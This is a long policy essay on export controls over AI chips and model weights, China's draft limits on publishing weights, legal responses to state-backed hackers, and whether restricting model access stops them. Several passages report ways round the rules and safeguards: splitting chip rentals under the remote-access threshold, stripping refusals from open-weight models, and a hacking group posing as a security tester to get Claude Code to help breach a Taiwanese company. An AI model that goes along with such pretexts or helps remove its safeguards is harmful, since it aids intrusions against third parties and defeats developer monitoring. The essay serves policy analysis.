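The Entity List requires American exporters to get a licence before they send a listed company goods, software or technology, but Americans may still download what the company publishes. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. Z.ai turned to Huawei chips for GLM-5 and went on to release GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing didn't stop the company from releasing new models, although it might have done better still with American chips.

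Listed companies could also buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the change for a year after trade negotiations with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026.

Sanctions are harsher. They freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it, and foreign banks usually refuse to deal with it too. If sanctioned, Moonshot would lose paying customers and investors, but it could still upload its model weights. Americans might still be allowed to download them, because the law behind most US sanctions doesn't let the president block the exchange of "informational materials", such as films and publications. In 2020 a federal judge cited that exemption when he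 stopped a ban on new downloads of TikTok, and a court might treat free model weights the same way.

A Lawfare article written before Kimi K3 came out argues that such measures can backfire, because Chinese AI companies follow their government's priorities partly out of dependence on it for scarce resources, and tighter controls deepen that dependence. Z.ai's move to Huawei chips fits this argument, although the company might have switched without the listing.

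US agencies issued a non-binding advisory on distillation in September 2026. In November, the Commerce Department issued a legally binding rule on computing power.

### Why a chip is easier to stop than a file

Chips are easier to control than model weights because every chip must be manufactured, shipped and paid for, while copying the weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. An eight-chip server to run them weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws over 10 kilowatts, so a hundred of these servers need a building with a large power supply. If customs officers intercept 90% of smuggled chips, the buyer gets a tenth of the computing power. Blocking 90% of attempts to download the weights would not contain them, because a single successful download can be copied for everyone else.

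The chips used for frontier models also come from few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's. US law covers many chips made abroad because they depend on American technology or software. The November rule kept that provision's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

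BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, has restricted advanced chips for China since October 2022. It rates each chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The strictest controls begin at a total processing performance of 4,800. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to export chips like the H200 to China. It now decides case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips (Mayer Brown, 2026). Exporters must certify several things about the sale and identify any remote users located in certain countries. Two H200 servers can run Kimi K3, so a Chinese company can legally buy enough hardware to run the model if the sale is licensed.

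Chip controls matter more for training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, would occupy about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so a developer can't easily scatter them among many small sites. Serving a model to the public also takes a lot of hardware. A company running a million agents at once would need 5,000 B300 servers, or 40,000 chips, by the earlier estimate of 200 agents per server. Moonshot evidently had too few chips, since it had to turn away subscribers to Kimi K3.

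### Smuggling and Chinese production

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024 despite export controls, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of them relabelled with the name of a made-up company.

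The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips and that some of those chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of renting chips to Chinese companies. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been a crime, but American export rules had long left chip rentals largely unrestricted.

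China also makes its own AI chips. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 that year, far fewer than Nvidia. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and US controls also cover the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Huawei partly got round these limits by using a foreign factory. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component in one of its AI processors, and TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer that had apparently ordered it. The November rule tightens the checks that chip factories and packagers must make on their customers, to catch such orders.

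Software has been another obstacle, because most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a Chinese commentator who says domestic products are rapidly eroding Nvidia's software advantage, and that open-weight models can help. This is plausible, since anyone can adapt a published model to a Huawei chip without waiting for its developer.

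The same article describes open weights as a way for China to compensate for having less computing power than the US, because developers around the world can improve the models its companies publish. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that now worry US officials, though they have probably also kept those models weaker. Both effects are hard to measure because there is no Chinese industry with free access to chips for comparison.

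### Renting chips abroad

For years Chinese companies could lawfully use advanced chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS had long held that remote use, including the use of rented computing power, is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, according to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*. A Chinese company could then no longer equip its own data centre in Malaysia with these chips without a licence, but it could still rent computing power from a data centre that a Malaysian company owned.

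The government also weakened its own rule for a time. When Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left doubt about whether chips bound for Chinese companies outside China still needed a licence. About a year later, Commerce said they needed one. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centres could keep using the chips they had already received, and that nobody knew how many there were.

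BIS issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it already binds companies while BIS collects public comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) described the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

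The rule controls the chips rather than the rental. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies with a parent in one of those countries count too. Shipping a chip is plainly an export, so BIS avoids much of the argument over whether access is one. Congress may settle that argument with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* warns that the bill could force cloud companies to change how they comply with export law.

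Morrison Foerster describe several provisions that close obvious ways round the rule:

- A data centre can't split a large customer among connected buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of sites that work as a unit.
- A later change of use counts. An operator that bought chips for European customers may need a licence before it turns them over to a Chinese one.
- Building an American chip into a foreign-made server doesn't free it from control, however small the American share of the product.

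Data centres that already served such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. According to Stan, Commerce may impose import restrictions or further licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

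Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers. Suppliers have to check for direct and indirect ownership from the listed countries, but an intelligence service that rents servers will do so through a front company with a clean record, and a small order attracts little attention.

It might not even need to deceive anyone, because the threshold leaves room for a large hacking operation. In H200s, 12 million TPP comes to

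12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is enough for 47 pairs of servers. Each pair could run a copy of Kimi K3 for about 200 agents, which makes more than 9,000 agents in total. The same chips could repeat Kimi K2's training run in under four months, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them over ten years.

Agents can also work from several places at once. A customer could rent 500 chips in one data centre and 500 in another, unconnected one, and neither rental would exceed the limit. Training a large model across both groups would be slow and difficult, but a hacking team could give each group different targets. The rule therefore suits its stated purpose of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, but it was not designed to stop anyone from running an existing model.

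### China considers limits of its own

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all have to obey Chinese law, so Beijing can forbid them to publish a model's weights, which Washington cannot do. Beijing began to consider doing so in the summer of 2026.

China's Ministry of Commerce led private talks that started in June and also involved the state planning agency. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as a ban on public release. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials also discussed restricting funding for AI start-ups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak a company's model technology.

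FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the talks to growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks, and compares them with the American order against Anthropic in June. The concern is reasonable, since a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3 can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. Fear of dissidents is a less likely motive. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials feel secure at home because the main platforms require users to identify themselves and developers train some political discipline into the weights.

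But open weights have won Chinese companies users all over the world, and they partly make up for China's shortage of chips. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in which he supported openness as well as security and control. Webster thought the balance between them was still undecided in August.

One compromise is tiered openness, with rules that depend on a model's capability. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes an unofficial proposal from a round table of legal scholars, along with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials would have to decide where each tier begins and move the boundaries as models improve. A fixed boundary would soon cover ordinary models, but if the rules always restricted only the very best models, within a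 year they would no longer cover today's most dangerous one.

A domestic-only tier would slow the spread of the strongest weights, but perhaps not by much. If China held back each leading model for six months, downloadable Chinese models would trail the best closed models by about nine months instead of three. But Amazon's Ergo was only about six months behind in December 2026, so American companies would become the source of the strongest open-weight models, and the overall lag for open-weight models would only double, to about six months. The Chinese and American governments would both have to act to lengthen it further.

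### The draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft catalogue of 23 AI technologies whose export it would prohibit or restrict. Under China's export system, a company may not transfer a prohibited technology abroad and needs a licence to transfer a restricted one. The government has used such a list for political ends before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China restricted the export of technology for personalised recommendations, which gave it a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

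The draft exempts access through an API, so a foreign company could still send prompts to Alibaba's servers, and Chinese developers would keep the income from API use. Downloadable weights are harder to fit into the system because a foreigner who downloads them receives the technology itself. If China treated publication as a transfer abroad, a developer would need a licence to release any model that used a restricted technology, and could not release one that used a prohibited technology.

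China would leave hosted access open and restrict the weights, which is nearly the reverse of the American position. US law exempts published weights, and in June the Commerce Department tried to restrict hosted access. The Chinese approach has an advantage in preventing misuse, since a developer can still cut off a hosted user. It also suits a government that wants foreigners to depend on Chinese services and send their data to China.

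CNAS read the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article published a week after the draft, argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. Moonshot supported this milder reading when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft. However, a draft isn't binding, and a developer that expected strict rules would have had a reason to publish early.

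### What a state agency would lose

| Measure | Whom it binds | What a Chinese agency would lose | What a Russian, Iranian or North Korean agency would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on using Chinese models | American companies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Entity List and sanctions | American suppliers; under sanctions, nearly everyone who deals with Americans | Some quality, if Chinese developers fall behind | The same, through weaker downloads |
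| Chip controls | Chipmakers and exporters | Some ability to train frontier models and run them on a huge scale | Most of its chance to train a strong model |
| Remote-access rule | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Large rentals in its own companies' names | The same |
| Chinese limits on publishing weights | Chinese developers | Nothing | New Chinese weights, though not hosted access |

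Chip controls are the only American measure discussed here that could significantly restrict a state agency, but they work slowly. An agency with a hundred servers needs 800 chips, about 0.6% of the number CNAS estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024. Even if better enforcement stopped 99% of the smuggling, the remaining 1,400 chips would be more than enough for those servers. The Chinese government could also take chips from its own companies, and would supply its intelligence services with computing power long before Moonshot's subscribers got any.

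Chip controls have a more lasting effect on training, because an agency can't run a model that nobody has trained. If the controls delay the best Chinese model by six months, they delay every agency that relies on Chinese models by the same amount. Defenders could use that time to find and fix flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

A Chinese ban on publication would help American defenders against criminals and smaller states, but it could make Chinese agencies relatively stronger. Those agencies would still have access to the newest Chinese models, while security teams in other countries could no longer download those models and study what they can do. Foreign governments would know less about the tools that Chinese hackers might use against them.

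## What law can do about hackers who work for a state

Governments can also act against the hackers themselves, whatever model they use. Criminal law covers most of what foreign hackers do to a victim, but police can't arrest them in a country that protects them. Sanctions and seizures make hacking harder but don't stop most of it. A victim state can hold the state behind the hackers responsible under international law, but it needs proof that is hard to get and even harder to publish. AI laws offer little help because they mostly exempt national security work.

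### Making a law and enforcing it abroad

International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may make it a crime for a foreigner abroad to harm people on its territory, but its police may not arrest that foreigner in another country without that country's consent.

The classic case on how far a state's law reaches is the *Lotus* case, decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey arrested the French officer of the watch when the steamer reached Constantinople. The court held that Turkey could prosecute him for what he had done on a French ship, but that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission.

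American law sets rules for hackers abroad as well as at home. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, including those outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communications. A hacker in Shanghai who breaks into a Texas university's computers commits an American crime, whether or not they use an AI model.

Hacking laws are hard to enforce against people who work for a foreign state. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have no extradition treaties with the United States, and Chinese and Russian law forbids handing over their own citizens. American prosecutors therefore usually have to wait until a hacker travels. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) counted 93 foreign nationals whom the US had charged since 2014 in cases of hacking or online influence linked to a state. Only 6% of them, about six people, had been arrested.

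### The i-Soon defendants and Xu Zewei

In March 2025, the US charged employees of the contractor i-Soon and two Chinese police officers who had allegedly directed its hacking. According to the Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and police ministries, and its targets included the US Defense Intelligence Agency and four Asian foreign ministries. All ten defendants were at large, and the announcement gave them good reason to avoid countries that might extradite them.

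Prosecutors kept Xu Zewei's indictment secret until after Italian police arrested him in Milan on 3 July 2025. He was there on holiday with his wife, according to The Record, and said the police had the wrong man.

The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that Xu worked for the company Shanghai Powerock and took orders from officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau. In February 2020 he allegedly told one of them that he had hacked a Texas university, and three days later the officer told him to target the email accounts of particular researchers working on COVID-19. Prosecutors also connect him to Hafnium, a campaign against Microsoft's email servers that the FBI says compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

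Xu's extradition took almost ten months. An Italian court ruled in April 2026 that Italy could extradite him, and the government then decided to do so, as Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026) reported. He appeared in court in Houston on 27 April, more than six years after the first alleged break-in, and pleaded not guilty to all nine counts, according to TechCrunch's *Hacker who allegedly carried out cyberattacks for China is extradited to US*. The maximum sentences total 97 years, although judges rarely impose anything near that. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large.

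Xu's case shows that prosecutors can eventually get a contractor arrested if he goes on holiday abroad. Intelligence officers are likely to be harder to arrest this way, because their employers can forbid them to travel. The FBI described Xu as one of many contractors who do such work for China, so his arrest probably did little harm to the Shanghai bureau.

Hinck and Maurer point out that prosecutors have to choose between keeping charges secret, which makes an arrest more likely, and making them public. Public charges can support an accusation against a state with detailed evidence and show defenders which tools and techniques the hackers used. Making charges public is usually the better choice when the hackers will never leave China.

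### Sanctions and seizures

When the US charged the i-Soon defendants, it also charged two other Chinese hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. CyberScoop reported that the government, which had already sanctioned Yin, also sanctioned Zhou and his company and offered rewards of up to $2 million for each man. An American AI developer or cloud company can't knowingly serve a sanctioned front company, but the front company's owners can register another under a different name.

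Authorities can seize the domains and servers a hacker uses without catching the hacker. In the same case, the FBI obtained a warrant for four internet domains and an account for a rented server, according to the Justice Department's *In the Matter of the Seizure of Four Domains*. Such a warrant works when the company that registers the domain or runs the server has to obey the court. If a hacker runs an open-weight model on a rented American server, the FBI can seize that server too, but it can't seize one in Moscow.

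The government can also clean up victims' computers. In April 2021, with a court's permission, the FBI removed web shells that the Hafnium hackers had installed on hundreds of computers in the United States. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder control a server remotely.

Researchers have found more evidence that these measures disrupt hackers than that they deter them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce on cyber sanctions in September 2025. The taskforce found that sanctions worked best against the companies hackers depend on, such as hosting providers and services that disguise cryptocurrency payments, according to Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”*. It found little evidence that the European Union's sanctions had caused major financial disruption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber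 Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*.

Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026), in *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, reached a similar conclusion about groups that hack for Russia or with its tolerance. They cite some evidence that ransomware attacks fell significantly after police targeted the gangs' servers and finances. But the gangs often reorganised or switched methods, and most of the businesses that supplied them survived.

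Deterrence is difficult to measure because nobody can count the attacks that hackers decided against. The strongest example is China's 2015 promise to stop stealing American companies' secrets for commercial gain, which followed the first US charges against Chinese military hackers. The security company FireEye recorded a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun before the promise, and China was reorganising its military at the time. Any effect the charges had was temporary, as Hinck and Maurer write that the agreement had broken down by late 2018.

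### When a state is responsible for a hacker

A state breaks international law when conduct that legally counts as its own violates one of its obligations. The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, written by the UN's International Law Commission, set out whose conduct counts. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as a military hacking unit, and of bodies that its law empowers to exercise government authority. It is also responsible for the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

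International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped to fight the government of Nicaragua, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. An international criminal tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, under which a state that helps plan a group's operations can be responsible even if it does not order each one. The International Court of Justice kept the stricter test in 2007.

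Prosecutors say that the contractor i-Soon carried out some hacks at the Chinese government's request and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell the government what it had stolen.

| The state's part in a hack | Is the state responsible for the hack? |
|---|---|
| Its own officers carried it out | Yes |
| An officer told a contractor which mailboxes to break into, as alleged in Xu's case | Yes, if the victim can prove the instruction |
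| It bought data that a contractor had already stolen | Probably not |
| It gave a group money and tools but did not direct the operation | No, under the "effective control" test |
| It left a criminal gang alone | No, though it may have broken a separate duty to prevent harm |

By the same reasoning, a government that gave a gang a capable model that doesn't refuse requests would not automatically be responsible for every attack the gang made with it, but it might still be responsible for supplying the model. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that arming and training the contras was itself unlawful.

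The victim must also show that the hack broke international law. No general rule clearly forbids peacetime espionage, although some states argue that breaking into computers on their territory violates their sovereignty. China could therefore be responsible for the theft of COVID-19 research and still deny having broken international law.

The duty to prevent harm would help most against governments that tolerate criminals. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate other states' rights. France, Germany and Japan consider this duty binding online. The United States, Britain and Israel doubt that states have accepted it as law in cyberspace, and a UN document lists it among voluntary norms. If it is binding, a victim state could act against Russia for knowingly sheltering a ransomware gang without having to prove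 that Russia controlled it. Russia would only have to take reasonable steps to stop the attacks.

### What a victim state may do in return

Any state may respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over cyberattacks it blamed on Iran.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling another government's server, but that international law permits in response to an unlawful act. They must be intended to make the responsible state stop or repair the damage, and they must be proportionate and not involve force. Before taking countermeasures, the victim state normally has to demand that the other state stop, although it can skip some procedural steps in an emergency. If it blames the wrong state, its countermeasure is itself unlawful. This is a serious risk when hackers imitate other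 groups or route their attacks through computers in third countries.

Individual hackers can also be guilty of war crimes, and prosecutors don't have to show that a state controlled them. Hakmeh and colleagues report that Ukraine's security service was preparing evidence for the International Criminal Court about an attack on Kyivstar, the country's largest telecoms operator. But the court has no police force, so it depends on governments to make arrests.

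### Why proof is difficult

To identify an attacker, investigators compare the attack's methods, malware and servers with those of earlier ones, and consider who would have wanted to attack that victim. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) defines high confidence as seeing no plausible alternative, and moderate confidence as having clear evidence when others could still have done it. The same document ranks a conviction as the most authoritative public finding, followed by an indictment, an official statement and then a security company's research.

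By that ranking, the accusations about AI-assisted espionage are fairly weak. Anthropic, which attributed the September 2025 campaign to China, is a private company and would not normally have access to intercepted communications. A government might have better evidence but be unwilling to show it, because that could reveal an informant or a tapped network.

Courts make this problem worse. American prosecutors need only probable cause to indict but must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt at trial, and Hinck and Maurer note that intelligence is often inadmissible. The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave accusations against a state, and it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. China and Russia have not accepted it for disputes in general. Outside court, the United States and Britain maintain that they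 have no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation. Withholding it protects their sources but makes it easier for the accused state to deny the accusation.

Hosted AI models could help prosecutors because the developer has records of what someone did with an account. The records sometimes also show who that person was, as when a hacker asked Claude to edit his CV. They are not state secrets, and American investigators can demand them with a warrant and use them at trial. A hacker who runs an open-weight model on a private server leaves no such records with a developer.

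### AI laws that exempt national security

Governments could also try to restrict their own agencies' use of AI, but their AI laws mostly do not cover this. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private contractor. The EU had limited room to regulate these uses because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

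Because of the word "exclusively," a company that sells a hacking tool to both an intelligence agency and ordinary businesses must still follow the Act's rules for the civilian product. But an agency that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own espionage is outside the Act.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar effect, though they work differently. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company that supplied a model only to the Ministry of State Security would therefore appear to fall outside them. China's Data Security Law separately leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

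The United States has no general AI law. The White House's April 2025 rules on how federal agencies should use AI exclude national security systems, which have their own rules. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes Xu's alleged hacking a crime, has a broader exception. It doesn't prohibit lawfully authorised activity by American intelligence agencies, so their officers can do much the same to China without breaking it.

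The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still respect international law.

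## Does restricting access stop state-backed hackers?

Restricting access to AI models won't stop a well-funded state agency from breaking into a single network. It can keep the agency away from the newest models for some months, and it may hold back criminals and lone attackers, who have fewer ways to get a capable model. Whether a restriction makes people safer therefore depends mainly on how much it hinders those weaker attackers and how much it burdens defenders.

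### The argument against restrictions

The case against restrictions has four steps:

1. State-backed hackers can get capable model weights whatever a national rule says.
2. They can afford to run them.
3. The rule binds only lawful users and the developers in the country that makes it.
4. The rule therefore weakens defenders and leaves the attackers untouched.

Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers can make open-weight models more useful than closed ones by removing their refusals and training them further for hacking. He expects few attackers to rely on closed models, where specialist teams watch for them. He would give defenders wide, monitored access to the best closed models and have American companies release stronger open-weight models.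 Those models would also help some attackers, but he is more worried about Chinese models running commands on servers across democratic countries.

Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to focus on securing their systems. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, is more cautious and thinks restrictions may at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind.

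The argument is much stronger against some rules than others, and these writers had different rules in mind. Saxe objected mainly to the June order against Anthropic's models, and Uren later opposed a ban on foreign open-weight models.

### What Dario Amodei accepts

In a statement on 27 July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepted the argument against bans on use. He wrote that stopping American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would also not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression, since such a government would not need to publish its weights.

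Amodei still supports chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might agree to some cooperation because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

These measures would take effect before a strong model exists or before anyone publishes it, when a rule has the best chance of keeping the weights from a foreign agency. But a government that trains a model in secret, as in Amodei's own worst case, could skip the tests. Anthropic would also gain commercially if competitors could no longer distil Claude.

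### Published weights and weights that stay private

The first step of the argument holds for weights that are already public, and some state-backed hackers seem to be using such models. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. One group wrote attack code with DeepSeek, and another used it to map a company's internet domains. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and it is unclear whether the hackers ran their own copies or used a hosted service.

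Keeping a model's weights private can hinder state-backed hackers, but it doesn't always stop them. TeamT5's chief analyst said that Chinese hackers want Western models but need much more effort to get past their safeguards. One group posed as an engineer running a security test and got Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network.

Saxe has also conceded, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that closed models held attackers back for a time. He wrote that hackers who used the best models had to accept that the developer logged everything they did, which might later expose their methods and targets. He thought this had helped limit their use of AI agents until Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The first closed model he considers comparable, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, so if he is right, keeping such models on developers' servers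 restrained attackers for about seven months.

A ban on publishing a model's weights applies to the developer before any copies exist, whereas a ban on use affects only people who obey it. But if only one country bans publication, foreign hackers lose nothing as long as they can download a better model from elsewhere. In December 2026, an American ban would have blocked Amazon's Ergo, which is weaker than the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which it already keeps private by choice, every agency in the world could have a model about three months ahead of the best one it can download now, with no filters or logs.

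How much a delay is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the probability that defenders who get a model early will put protection in place before an adversary gets an equivalent model and before the head start ends:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which the adversary gets an equivalent model, and τ is the head start in years. Commey's illustrative figures are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and the adversary about a year. A four-month head start then succeeds about half the time. If defenders need two years on average and the adversary three months, even a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time.

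### One intrusion and thousands at once

State agencies can afford to run a capable model. GLM-5.2 runs on a single server with eight H200 chips. Kimi K3 needs more hardware, and TeamT5 had seen no attacks that used it and believed it was too expensive for hackers. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 chips, which would cost about $234,000 a month at $5 per chip-hour. A single B300 server would cost $29,000 a month but run fewer agents.

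Either sum is small for an intelligence service, but the larger one could be more than a contractor can afford. The security firm CyCraft found a Chinese company of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups for $44,500 to $74,000. One sale would pay for a single server for about two months, but not for one month of the recommended set-up.

Cost matters more when an attacker wants to break into thousands of networks. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that a shortage of skilled people used to limit tailored attacks to valuable targets. An attack makes money on average if

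p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success earns and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a success earns $10,000. A skilled person who works for 20 hours at $100 an hour costs $2,000, so at least one attempt in five has to succeed. AISI priced a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 at $46, and at that price one success in about 217 is enough. The $46 leaves out staff, other equipment and the cost of getting into the network in the first place, so the real threshold is higher. Even so, small targets become much more attractive. Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* gives wastewater plants as an example.

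Ten thousand such attempts would cost a state $460,000. Running them all at once would require many chips, so chip controls can restrict mass attacks more than single intrusions. However, the November rule on rented chips still allows thousands of agents to run.

In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Saxe said it was unclear how much AI agents would help the best hacking agencies, which already have talented staff and often work in small teams. He thought weaker programmes might gain more, because they could use agents instead of spending a decade training people. Limits on publishing models would also hold back these weaker programmes most, since few of them could get a strong model from a company in their own country.

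### The comparison with gun control

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open-weight models but would outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He compares the claim that a ban on dangerous weights would bind only the law-abiding to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that many governments ban guns anyway and that this makes their citizens much safer. Hugging Face and the American cloud companies would have to comply with a ban on a model, and he expects that anyone who still wanted it would have to look for it on the dark web, alongside other illegal goods.

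The comparison with gun laws works for attackers who take the easiest route. A teenager who can't find a model on Hugging Face or rent a server to run it may give up. The comparison works less well for states, because a country's gun laws don't disarm foreign armies. Weights are also harder to suppress than guns because a single surviving copy can be duplicated for everyone. MacCarthy accepts that the real gap is offshore, where American law can't easily reach, and wants the United States and China to cooperate on closing it.

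Organised criminals are somewhere in between. They could probably get a banned model that was already circulating, but they can't download one that nobody has published. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that within about two weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking.

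Commey's model shows why publication can matter most for the weakest attackers. If a model gives someone useful ability q, publishing it adds on average

q × e^(−λt)

to what they would have had after t years without publication, because they might have found a substitute by then. With Commey's illustrative rates, publication adds 39% of q to sophisticated adversaries after one year and 50% to defenders. Opportunists with almost no other way to get such a model gain nearly all of q. A rule can therefore fail to stop states and still prevent harm.

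### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known evidence that restrictions hurt defenders comes from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. AI agents got into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. Staff had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened.

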